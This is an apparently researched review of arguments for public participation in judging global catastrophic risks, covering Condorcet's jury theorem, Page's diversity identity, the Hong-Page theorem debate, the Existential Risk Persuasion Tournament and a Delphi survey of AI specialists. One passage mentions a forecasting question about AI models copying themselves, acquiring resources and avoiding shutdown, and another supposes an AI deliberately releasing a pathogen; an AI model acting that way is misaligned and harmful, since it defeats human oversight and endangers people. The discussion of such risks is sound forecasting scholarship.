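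They propose leaving most estimation to a more varied group of specialists and giving the public a large role in judging which risks are acceptable. They define democracy as a procedure in which many people with different ways of thinking have equal power, deliberate together and then combine their preferences, for example by majority vote. An open comment page would not meet this definition, because its users have no vote and may never discuss anything with each other.

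They don't say who would convene a global assembly, what would happen if assemblies in two countries disagreed, or whether citizens could amend a recommendation as well as reject it.

### Older arguments for participation

Scholars of environmental risk made similar arguments decades earlier. Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the EPA, gave three reasons for involving the public in decisions about risk. The normative reason is that leaving such decisions to technical experts is incompatible with democratic ideals. The substantive reason is that lay people's judgments about risk can be as sound as experts', and sometimes sounder. The instrumental reason is that participation makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) describes how scholars have since used these reasons to evaluate participation, asking whether it made a decision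 more democratic, better informed or easier to accept.

*Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (Fiorino, 1989) reviews research showing that lay people consider not only the probability and size of the harm but also whether they consented to the risk, who would be liable and whether they can trust the institution in charge. Fiorino regards these concerns as democratic values rather than mistakes. In Woburn, Massachusetts, the public gave scientists and officials information about disease related to waste.

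As evidence for the instrumental reason, Fiorino describes a survey in five Massachusetts towns about accepting a hazardous waste facility. Offering compensation made almost no difference to residents' willingness to accept the facility. The most effective offer was to let local officials and citizens carry out regular safety inspections. However, the survey measured what people said they would accept, and it concerned a local site. If a laboratory posed a global risk, the eight billion people exposed to it could not all take part in inspections.

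An agency that cares only about acceptance might hold hearings just to calm its opponents. Fiorino complained that participation often came too late and served mainly to identify likely opponents. He thought amateurs should ideally take part directly, talk face to face over a period of time and share in the decision.

In *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz (1993) classify problems by how uncertain the system is and how much depends on the decision. When both are low, scientists can apply standard methods and check each other's work. Funtowicz and Ravetz think this is not enough when either is very high. They call the science of such problems "post-normal" and want an "extended peer community" of everyone with a stake in the issue to check the quality of the evidence.

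Funtowicz uses sea-level rise as an example in *A quick guide to post-normal science*. Its causes are very uncertain, people disagree about what to save, and time is running out. Suppose engineers use a computer model to plan a sea wall. Residents couldn't check the model's equations, but they might know that the main evacuation road floods every winter, or object that the model gives a cemetery no value. Either point would improve the analysis before anyone votes on the wall.

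The idea of an extended peer community is harder to apply to a global risk, because everyone has a stake in it. Someone still has to decide whose comments to read and which are correct. Having a stake also doesn't make someone a good judge of evidence, and some people have an interest in hiding it. Such a community therefore seems most useful for finding omissions and questionable assumptions, which specialists can then investigate.

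### Whether the portrait is fair

Cremer announced the 2021 paper on a forum of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of the field. In the announcement, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021), she wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent the paper's publication because they feared offending funders. She didn't know whether their fears were justified. Several funders replied that such criticism wouldn't count against anyone, and some offered to pay for more of it. Still, researchers who expect to lose a grant may censor themselves even if no funder wants them to.

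The scholars who tried to prevent publication also told her that the techno-utopian approach didn't exist, or at least didn't dominate the field. Cremer and Kemp had described it as an ideal type, a simplified model that individual scholars match to different degrees, much as people speak of capitalism even though capitalist countries differ. This makes their claim hard to disprove, because a scholar can reject transhumanism and still appear to work within the approach.

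*Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism*, a reply to a different critic, accepts many criticisms of Bostrom but argues that newer work, especially Ord's, avoids them. Cremer and Kemp had anticipated this defence, saying that Ord's definition was neutral in theory but he still devoted much of his final chapter to an admiring account of expansion into space.

Some researchers have since accepted part of the criticism. After a workshop on pluralism in May 2023, a group of attendees from several institutions wrote in the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* that the field did not yet have the variety of methods and perspectives it needed. Because they had attended the workshop, they may have been more sympathetic to the criticism than most of their colleagues.

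Commenters on Cremer's post also objected to the paper's account of Bostrom. They pointed out that he recommends extreme surveillance only if his hypothesis is true, says he isn't sure that it is, and discusses at length how despots could abuse such a system. Cremer answered that how readers interpret Bostrom matters more than what he intended. He had published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted the idea in a TED talk. Her answer supports the warning about misuse, but the paper should still have made clear that his recommendation was conditional.

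A commenter called Rubi accused Cremer and Kemp of ignoring the case for differential technological development, or speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. They had written that it was unclear why this would be easier than a ban. An obvious reason is that a single country or charity can speed up vaccine research alone, while a ban fails if one capable country ignores it. Cremer replied that the policy lacked peer-reviewed support and that no paper could address every counterargument, but this counterargument seems too important to leave out.

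Another commenter couldn't see how Cremer and Kemp could support halting technologies while opposing global governance, since the great powers would be unlikely to give up a military advantage without global coordination. The weather treaty suggests that states can sometimes agree on a ban without a world government, although weather modification was probably easier to give up than a technology with large commercial and military benefits.

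### Caution, carelessness and future people

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that many people consider the public far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. They take this as evidence that citizens would not ignore global catastrophes. But excessive caution can also do harm. If a country rejects nuclear power and burns more coal instead, the extra pollution and warming are a response risk.

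The public can also be careless. The research that Fiorino reviewed found that people tend to discount familiar, voluntary and unlikely dangers, partly because they assume that they are personally immune. They worry much more about unfamiliar dangers and possible catastrophes. An assembly might therefore take engineered pandemics seriously and neglect a slow, familiar danger. Fiorino argues that people can move beyond their first reactions if they have time, information and a chance to talk. Some climate assemblies have recommended sweeping changes. An opinion poll doesn't give people that time, information or discussion, so it is poor evidence for how an assembly would decide.

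Some disagreements would remain after any amount of discussion. Cremer and Kemp wrote that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not consider a future without industry abhorrent. One commenter replied that almost half of all children would die young in such a future. Another answered that some moral codes could accept it and others could not, which was Cremer and Kemp's point.

Rubi also objected that the paper didn't discuss how to include future generations in a democracy. Present voters and future people both lose if everyone dies in 2040, and Cremer and Kemp rely on this shared interest when they say that voters are unlikely to tolerate catastrophic risks to themselves. But the interests of present and future people diverge when the sacrifices are made now and the benefits come much later. Voters might refuse a 1% tax to prevent a disaster in 2200, even though the people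 alive in 2200 would gladly have paid it.

Experts have no mandate from future people either, and they disagree about what those people would want. Fiorino notes that the public is especially worried about hazards that affect future generations, so voters may care more about future people than self-interest would suggest. But future people still can't vote, and a majority of present voters could decide against their interests.

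### What participation costs

Sweden tried participation on a large scale during its dispute over nuclear power. From late 1973, social and political organisations ran about 10,000 study circles on energy for roughly a year, with an estimated 80,000 participants. The government expected citizens to support its plan to build more reactors once they were better informed.

According to Fiorino, a later survey found very little difference between the views of participants and non-participants. The circles did not noticeably improve public understanding, and many participants came away more confused than before. The government had hoped to reach blue-collar workers and other groups that had been inactive on the issue, but most participants were well educated and already involved in politics.

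The circles may still have been useful, because people can become more confused when they discover that a question is harder than they thought. But the survey does show that discussion may not produce agreement, and that an open invitation can still attract an unrepresentative group. Choosing participants by lottery could make the group more representative, although some of the people invited will still refuse.

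Fiorino replies that governments should design and test participation as carefully as they design technical analysis. The theorists he draws on blame low public knowledge on poor institutions rather than on people's limits. That may be true, but it is hard to refute, because a supporter can blame any failed experiment on bad design.

Robert Reich, whose work Fiorino discusses, accepted that public deliberation takes time and may create controversy. He would reserve it for decisions that involve important social values or are likely to have major effects on future generations. Cremer and Kemp's wording covers every policy recommendation that would reduce risk, probably more than any set of assemblies could handle. Under Reich's test, an assembly would consider a plan for worldwide surveillance, while engineers would choose the air filters for a virus laboratory.

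## When many judges are more accurate than a few experts

Cremer and Kemp argued for broad participation partly on the grounds that diverse groups make better judgments. Mathematicians have studied versions of this claim since the eighteenth century, and both sides cite their results. Each result holds only under certain conditions, and a small change in those conditions can favor experts over the crowd.

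### Majority votes

The oldest result is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each voter must have the same chance of being right, and that chance must be above 50%. The votes must also be independent, meaning that one person being right doesn't make anyone else more or less likely to be right. Under these conditions, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller group's, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth.

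Suppose three people each have a 60% chance of being right. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than any one member. The same calculation for larger groups gives these results:

| Group | Chance that each member is right | Chance that the majority is right |
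|---|---|---|
| 5 experts | 80% | 94% |
| 101 people | 60% | 98% |
| 101 people | 45% | 16% |

A majority vote of about 60 people who are each right 60% of the time would be as accurate as the five experts, and a vote of 101 would be more accurate. But if each person is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is much less likely to be right than a single member.

The theorem favours larger groups, so it supports enlarging an expert panel as much as replacing it with members of the public. Fifteen experts who are each right 80% of the time would reach a correct majority more than 99% of the time, which is more often than the 101 people would.

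### Why errors are shared

Independence is the condition that real groups most often fail to meet. If a thousand strangers vote in secret on whether a new AI model could break into a well-defended hospital network, none of them influences the others. But if they have all read the same news story about the model breaking into a practice network, and the story left out that the network had no defenders, many of them will make the same mistake.

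The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls influences that affect several voters at once common causes. They include shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even noise or heat in the room where people decide. If one voter is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the other voters are more likely to be wrong too.

Experts' errors also have common causes. Two epidemiologists who use the same computer model will both be wrong if the model underestimates how fast a virus spreads. Specialists who trained in the same department may have learned to ignore the same kind of evidence. Participants on an open platform can also share a source of error, since hundreds of them might ask the same chatbot for help and submit slightly different versions of one answer.

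For numerical estimates, a simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose n judges make errors that are equally large on average, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. If V is the variance of one judge's error, the variance of the group's average error is V × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. With m independent judges it would be V / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

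m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Actual judges | Effective number if r = 0 | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If the errors of different judges have a correlation of r, the effective number of independent judges can never exceed 1/r. With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand judges are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and the last 900 add almost nothing. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.1 would do better than that thousand. An organiser who already has a hundred participants should therefore look for people who use different evidence and methods, rather than more people like the existing ones.

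The formula also assumes that errors average to zero over many questions. If everyone always guesses 20% too low, the group's average will also be 20% too low.

Shared evidence limits majority votes in a similar way. Suppose each voter has a 70% chance of being right on the 80% of questions where the evidence is sound, and a 30% chance on the other 20%, where it is misleading. A majority of 101 voters is then almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 80% of the time. Each voter is right 62% of the time overall, and if their votes were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Adding more voters who share the same evidence would not raise the majority's accuracy above 80%, so a single specialist who is right 85% of the time would be more accurate than a crowd of any size.

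Theorists can restore independence by considering only cases with the same common causes, such as all the questions with misleading evidence. But in some of those cases most voters will be wrong, which breaks Condorcet's other condition, competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It defends the claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but rejects the stronger claim that huge groups are infallible. In the example, the crowd is still right much more often than one voter, 80% of the time compared with 62%.

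### Averages and Page's identity

Many questions about risk call for a number instead of a yes or no. The social scientist Scott Page uses an identity, an equation that is true for any set of numbers, to show how diversity affects a group's average estimate:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

Suppose three people estimate how many hospitals ransomware will shut down next year. They guess 2, 6 and 13, for an average of 7, and the true number turns out to be 10.

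| Estimate | Squared error | Squared distance from the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 25 |
| 6 | 16 | 1 |
| 13 | 9 | 36 |
| Average | 29.67 | 20.67 |

The group is wrong by 3, so its squared error is 9, which equals 29.67 − 20.67. The low guesses and the high guess partly cancel out. Because a variance can't be negative, the group's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. But the group may not be more accurate than its best member. Here the person who guessed 13 was also wrong by 3, so anyone who knew in advance whom to trust could have done just as well using that guess alone.

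Adding diversity does not always reduce error, though people sometimes take the identity to mean that it does. As Romaniega (2023) explains in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, both terms on the right depend on the same estimates, so changing the variance usually changes the members' average error too. If the third person had guessed 22 instead of 13, the variance would have risen to 74.67 and the group's average would have been exactly right. With a guess of 34, the variance would have risen to 202.67, but the group's squared error would have risen from 9 to 16. Page has written that choosing the most diverse forecasters makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate ones.

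The identity also doesn't determine which scale to use. Suppose one scientist puts the yearly chance of a laboratory-made pandemic at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in a billion, a disagreement about as large as the one over influenza research. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200. Averaging the logarithms of the two estimates, which treats each factor of ten as an equal step, gives about 1 in 316,000. The identity holds on both scales, but a regulator might ban the research if the chance is 1 in 200 and allow it if the chance is 1 in 316,000.

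### The Hong-Page theorem

Condorcet's theorem and Page's identity concern groups that combine finished answers. Hong and Page's 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, studies people who improve on each other's answers, and concludes that a team of randomly selected problem solvers can beat a team of the best individual performers. Page later summed this up as "diversity trumps ability". Hong and Page used "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* notes that this doesn't necessarily mean differences in race, gender, age or life experience.

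A small example adapted from Romaniega shows how the theorem works. Three engineers have four possible plans for protecting a hospital's computers, with scores from 25 to 100. Each engineer starts from a given plan and improves it as far as they can.

| Starting plan and score | Ana reaches | Ben reaches | Carla reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (25) | B | A | B |
| B (50) | B | C | B |
| C (75) | D | C | C |
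| D (100) | D | D | D |
| Average final score | 75 | 69 | 69 |

Ana is the best engineer on average, but if she starts from plan A, she gets stuck at B, and so would ten copies of her. Ben can move the team from B to C, and Ana can then move it from C to D. Together they always reach the best plan.

The theorem applies if the following conditions hold:

- Everyone scores the options in the same way. There is one best option, and no two options have the same score.
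- Nobody ever replaces an option with a worse one, and everyone recognises the best option when they reach it.
- No individual can reach the best option from every starting point.
- Whenever the current option isn't the best, somebody in the pool can improve it.
- One individual has a higher average score than everyone else.
- People take turns until nobody can make an improvement, and extra copies of the same person add nothing.

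The organiser also needs an unlimited supply of copies of each person. Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, illustrates this with dice in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Suppose there are six problem solvers, one for each face of a die, and number 1 is the best. Fifty throws form the random team, which almost certainly includes all six. Ten thousand throws almost certainly include at least fifty copies of number 1, and fifty of those form the team of the best. By assumption, the random team always finds the best answer and the copies of number 1 sometimes don't.

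### Thompson's criticism and the replies

Thompson argued that the theorem was false as Hong and Page stated it and trivial once corrected. Hong and Page had left out the condition that no two options have the same score. Without it, people can move back and forth between two equally good options without anyone finding a better one. With the condition added, the theorem compares a group that is assumed to always succeed with an individual who is assumed to sometimes fail.

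She also thought the theorem had nothing to do with hiring. An employer can't choose fifty workers from six applicants, and people painting a house would divide up the walls, whereas copies of a computer program would all paint the same one.

Daniel Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) replies that her objections are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid, and that she misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics. Kuehn thought a rule for breaking ties would supply the missing condition. Romaniega answers that such a rule only chooses between the tied options and can't help anyone find a better one. Assuming that somebody can always make an improvement repairs the theorem, but Romaniega thinks this makes the result even more obvious.

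Calling the theorem trivial doesn't show that its conclusion never holds, since every theorem follows from its assumptions. In the hospital example, two weaker engineers, Ben and Carla, outperform the best one, Ana, because they get stuck in different places. Together they reach at least plan C from every starting point, which gives them an average score of 81 against Ana's 75. This contradicts Romaniega's claim that no group can outperform Ana unless it includes her.

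Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which doesn't depend on the theorem. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated it. The simulation placed 2,000 possible answers in a circle and gave each a random score from 1 to 100. Each problem solver had three numbers between 1 and 12. A solver with the numbers 4, 12 and 5 would check the answer four places ahead, move there if its score was higher, then check twelve places ahead, and so on until none of the three steps led to a higher score. Team members took turns, each starting where the last one stopped.

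The researchers compared teams of nine random problem solvers with teams of the nine best individuals on 1,000 different circles. The random teams scored 94.82 on average, compared with 92.53 for the teams of the best, and won 97.6% of the time. The teams of the best did worse because their members were too similar. On one circle, all nine used the numbers 4 and 12, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

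Thompson had also reproduced the result, but she attributed it to randomness, which often helps computer programs search. When she assembled the most diverse teams possible, they did worse than a typical random team. She measured diversity as Hong and Page had, by counting the positions in which two people's lists of numbers differed. By this measure, two people with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 are as different as possible, even though they use the same three steps. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Daniel Singer defends diversity as the explanation and argues that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure it. Grim and colleagues add that some diverse teams regularly beat random ones, which undermines Thompson's explanation.

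However, Grim and colleagues found that the "best" individuals were lucky rather than expert. The scores were random, so numbers that worked well on one circle were no better than any others on the next. A real expert on the fuel efficiency of cars should be able to judge next year's models as well as this year's. When the researchers gave neighbouring answers similar scores, skill carried over from one problem to another, and teams of experts typically beat more diverse teams. The results also depended on how team members worked together and how many methods were available.

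*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reports another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models can't reliably show when. Hong and Page's result is still useful, though modest, because it shows that choosing the most able individuals doesn't always produce the best team. As Mayo-Wilson points out, it seems obvious that a relay coach should pick the fastest runners, and many people assume that the same rule works for every team. An organisation that already employs four excellent malware analysts may gain more from a hospital engineer than from a fifth analyst, but this is no reason to replace the analysts with people who know nothing about computers.

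### Landemore's argument for democracy

The political theorist Hélène Landemore defines democracy as deliberation that includes everyone on equal terms, followed by a majority vote. She argues that it is likely to produce better answers than rule by a few, because a group's cognitive diversity, meaning the variety of models its members use to understand how the world works, matters more than their individual ability.

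Landemore's argument relies on nobody knowing what problems a country will face or which ways of thinking it will need. If a government knew that every problem for the next 30 years would concern ransomware, it could appoint a few people with complementary knowledge of it. Since governments can't predict their problems, she thinks the easiest solution is to include everyone, and she calls this extension of Hong and Page's work "Numbers Trump Ability". When that would make the group too large, she favours replacing elected representatives with people chosen at random. She accepts that an uninformed person may slow a discussion, but she expects the other participants to filter out bad arguments.

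Romaniega objects that the theorem assumes this filtering instead of proving it, because under its conditions nobody ever makes an answer worse. The conditions also guarantee that a large enough random group will agree unanimously on the best answer, but Landemore herself says deliberation rarely produces unanimity.

Romaniega offers a rival theorem in which ability trumps diversity. It compares a less diverse group whose members never make an answer worse with a very diverse group in which one person does so once. Disagreement can stop a discussion in this version, so the diverse group sometimes gets stuck on a poor answer, while the other group always finds the best one. Romaniega builds his conclusion into his assumptions, as he says Hong and Page did, and he doesn't claim that his theorem describes society. But it shows how much Landemore's argument depends on participants never making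 an answer worse.

Romaniega argues that uncertainty about future problems is instead a reason to require some minimum ability, because nobody can know which citizens will be able to handle them. But somebody would have to design a test of that ability, and people with unusual and useful knowledge might fail it. So Landemore's point about unpredictable problems is still a good reason not to choose a permanent group by one narrow standard, even though Hong and Page's theorem doesn't prove that everyone should take part.

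### Which conditions real risk questions meet

How well the conditions hold depends on the question. "How many hospitals will ransomware shut down next year?" has a right answer that people can check within months. Forecasting tournaments can show who is good at such questions and whether their errors are correlated. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reviews earlier research which found that diversity matters more than individual ability for estimating quantities, but that ability tends to matter more for difficult technical problems.

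"Will AI cause a global catastrophe by 2040?" also has a right answer, but nobody has a record of answering questions like it. Being right more than half the time isn't enough. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, someone who always answers "no" will be right 99% of the time. A majority vote of such people would be just as accurate, but it would never warn anyone. A useful judge has to be more likely right than wrong both when a catastrophe is coming and when it isn't. Because catastrophes are so rare, it is almost impossible to know whether any group meets this condition.

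The independence of estimates is also doubtful for new risks, because there is so little evidence. Most people who estimate the danger from a new AI model, whether specialists or volunteers, have to rely on the same few published tests. If those tests are misleading, a platform with 10,000 participants could be as wrong as a committee of six. An organiser can keep participants from copying each other by collecting estimates before discussion, but this doesn't remove errors that come from evidence everyone has already seen. Recruiting people who have different evidence can reduce those errors.

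Hong and Page's conditions come closest to being realistic when people are looking for mistakes or missing possibilities and others can easily check what they find. If a volunteer discovers that a safety test left out a common hacking tool, the testers can add the tool and run the test again. A thousand people can search in many more places than six, and a useless suggestion takes up only the time needed to check it. This is a good reason to let many people help frame risks and review assessments.

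People can't check an estimate of the overall probability of a catastrophe in this way, so a group may not recognise the best answer even if one member has found it. *The more the merrier?* reports that large groups might not be preferable for complex problems when it is hard to show that an answer is correct.

All these results also require a right answer, or at least a best one. People who agree on how much a new AI model would add to ransomware losses can still disagree about whether its benefits justify the added losses. They then score the same options differently, which violates the first of Hong and Page's conditions. Romaniega notes that political philosophers such as John Rawls and Gerald Gaus expect reasonable people to keep disagreeing in this way.

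If value judgments can be correct or incorrect, as some philosophers believe, Condorcet's theorem could in principle apply to them. But anyone applying it would have to show that most people are right about such questions more often than not, which they could do only if they already knew the right answers. The case for letting the public judge which risks are acceptable must therefore rest on other grounds, such as fairness or the consent of the people who would bear the harm.

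## What forecasting tournaments and expert surveys show

The theorems describe when a crowd ought to beat a few experts, but checking whether it does requires a record of past estimates. Forecasting tournaments provide such records for short-run questions. Organisers ask whether particular events will happen soon, then score every forecast. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04 (0.2 × 0.2), and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7). People who score unusually well over many questions are called superforecasters. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at about 1.5% of the people who volunteer to make forecasts, who are already an unusual group.

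The evidence that superforecasters beat experts is weaker than their reputation suggests. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, pointed out that the most commonly cited study combined the two groups' forecasts in different ways. The organisers combined the amateurs' forecasts with a purpose-built algorithm, while the experts used a small prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the forecast. Amateurs who also used a prediction market did about as well as the experts.

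### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, compared superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of global risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

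Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed their forecasts online with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. In later stages, the two groups compared forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Each team wrote a shared document that gave the best argument for its median forecast, the case for higher and lower figures, and the points members still disagreed on.

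Prizes for accuracy are of little use for questions about 2100, because they couldn't be paid for decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommends adding reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. If the superforecasters' median for some risk is 1%, a participant who predicted 1.2% scores better than one who predicted 5%. The tournament paid bonuses for such predictions and for persuasive explanations. Reciprocal scoring encourages forecasters to understand each other's views, but it can't reveal a mistake they all share.

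The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* says that probably nothing in recorded history meets this definition of a catastrophe. The Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades.

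| Outcome by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction caused by a pathogen | 1.01% | 0.012% |

The groups differed by a factor of about two on catastrophe and six on extinction. In percentage points, they were furthest apart on AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. They differed by a larger factor on pathogens, more than 80, but only seven specialists in biological risk answered that question at the end. That question was also part of a separate survey with no written explanations, because the organisers feared that detailed arguments about deadly pathogens could become information hazards, meaning true information that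 could enable harm if it spread.

Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological questions with the institute, describes how teams estimated the chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. They usually started from the historical rate, which most put at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, or roughly 20% to 24% over the 78 years to 2100. Teams then lowered the figure because of vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance, or raised it because of travel and ageing populations. Most forecasters ended up below the historical rate.

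Past events were less useful for forecasting questions about biological weapons. Teams disagreed about whether to count attempted attacks or only successful ones, and most counted only attacks large enough to meet the question's definition. For most of these questions, no such attack had ever happened, so the starting point was zero.

The answers about pathogens are also hard to reconcile. Experts expected more deaths from engineered pathogens than superforecasters did, yet the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for laboratory escapes and biological weapons attacks, the most obvious ways for such a pathogen to spread. Williams suggests that the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as deliberate release by an AI. If they didn't, at least one group's overall estimate is inconsistent with its estimates for the individual routes.

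### Why the debate moved so few people

Neither side moved the other much, despite four months of discussion and payments for persuasion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when forecasts won't be scored for decades. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others would be.

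The format may have contributed. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the subject, and described his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. So in spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive debate between 22 people, some concerned about AI and others sceptical of the danger. Many spent 50 hours or more on it. They looked for short-run questions whose answers would bring the two sides together. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the participants expected the best of these questions to close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly 20.

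One question shows why the sceptics expected so little. The question was whether an independent body would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a conclusion would raise their estimate of a disaster from about 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. On average, then, they expected the question to raise their estimate by 0.009 percentage points.

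The two sides were much closer about the very long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when the danger will arrive, which affects how quickly a government should act.

It is also unclear whom the tournament's experts represent. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51% versus 19%). Eight of the 14 biological specialists who started were graduate students. Bridget Williams expects the specialists were more worried about catastrophes than people at a typical health security conference would be.

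The wording of a question can also change estimates greatly. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The two versions also gave different examples of probabilities, so the format may not explain all of the difference. Experts and superforecasters are more used to thinking about probabilities and are probably less easily swayed. But if the wording changed their answers by even a hundredth as much, the effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

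### How the short-run forecasts turned out

So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public who answered the same questions did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

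Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule can't warn of a catastrophe, so beating it on ordinary questions is a poor test of the ability to foresee one.

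Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability they assigned to results that AI systems had achieved by 2025.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
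| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' forecasts were closer than the superforecasters' on AI but further off on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Both results follow from the experts expecting faster change. Their smaller errors on AI therefore don't show that they understood technology better.

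The institute hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust. Its researchers sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. This is less surprising given that the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed about 45 short-run indicators. People who make similar forecasts about events by 2025 will have similar accuracy scores, even if they disagree about 2100.

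The superforecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, which is a good reason for them to reconsider their estimate of AI risk. But this doesn't show that the estimate is too low. The results so far bear only on how capable AI becomes, which is a separate question from whether it kills everyone.

### What 272 AI specialists estimated

The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked specialists about a much shorter period and a much lower level of harm. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. They came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

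For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for business as usual and once assuming cost-effective countermeasures. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The catastrophic level included more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as well as less tangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

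| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks were each given more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns against using these estimates to infer the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the researchers didn't ask about the risks jointly and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸).

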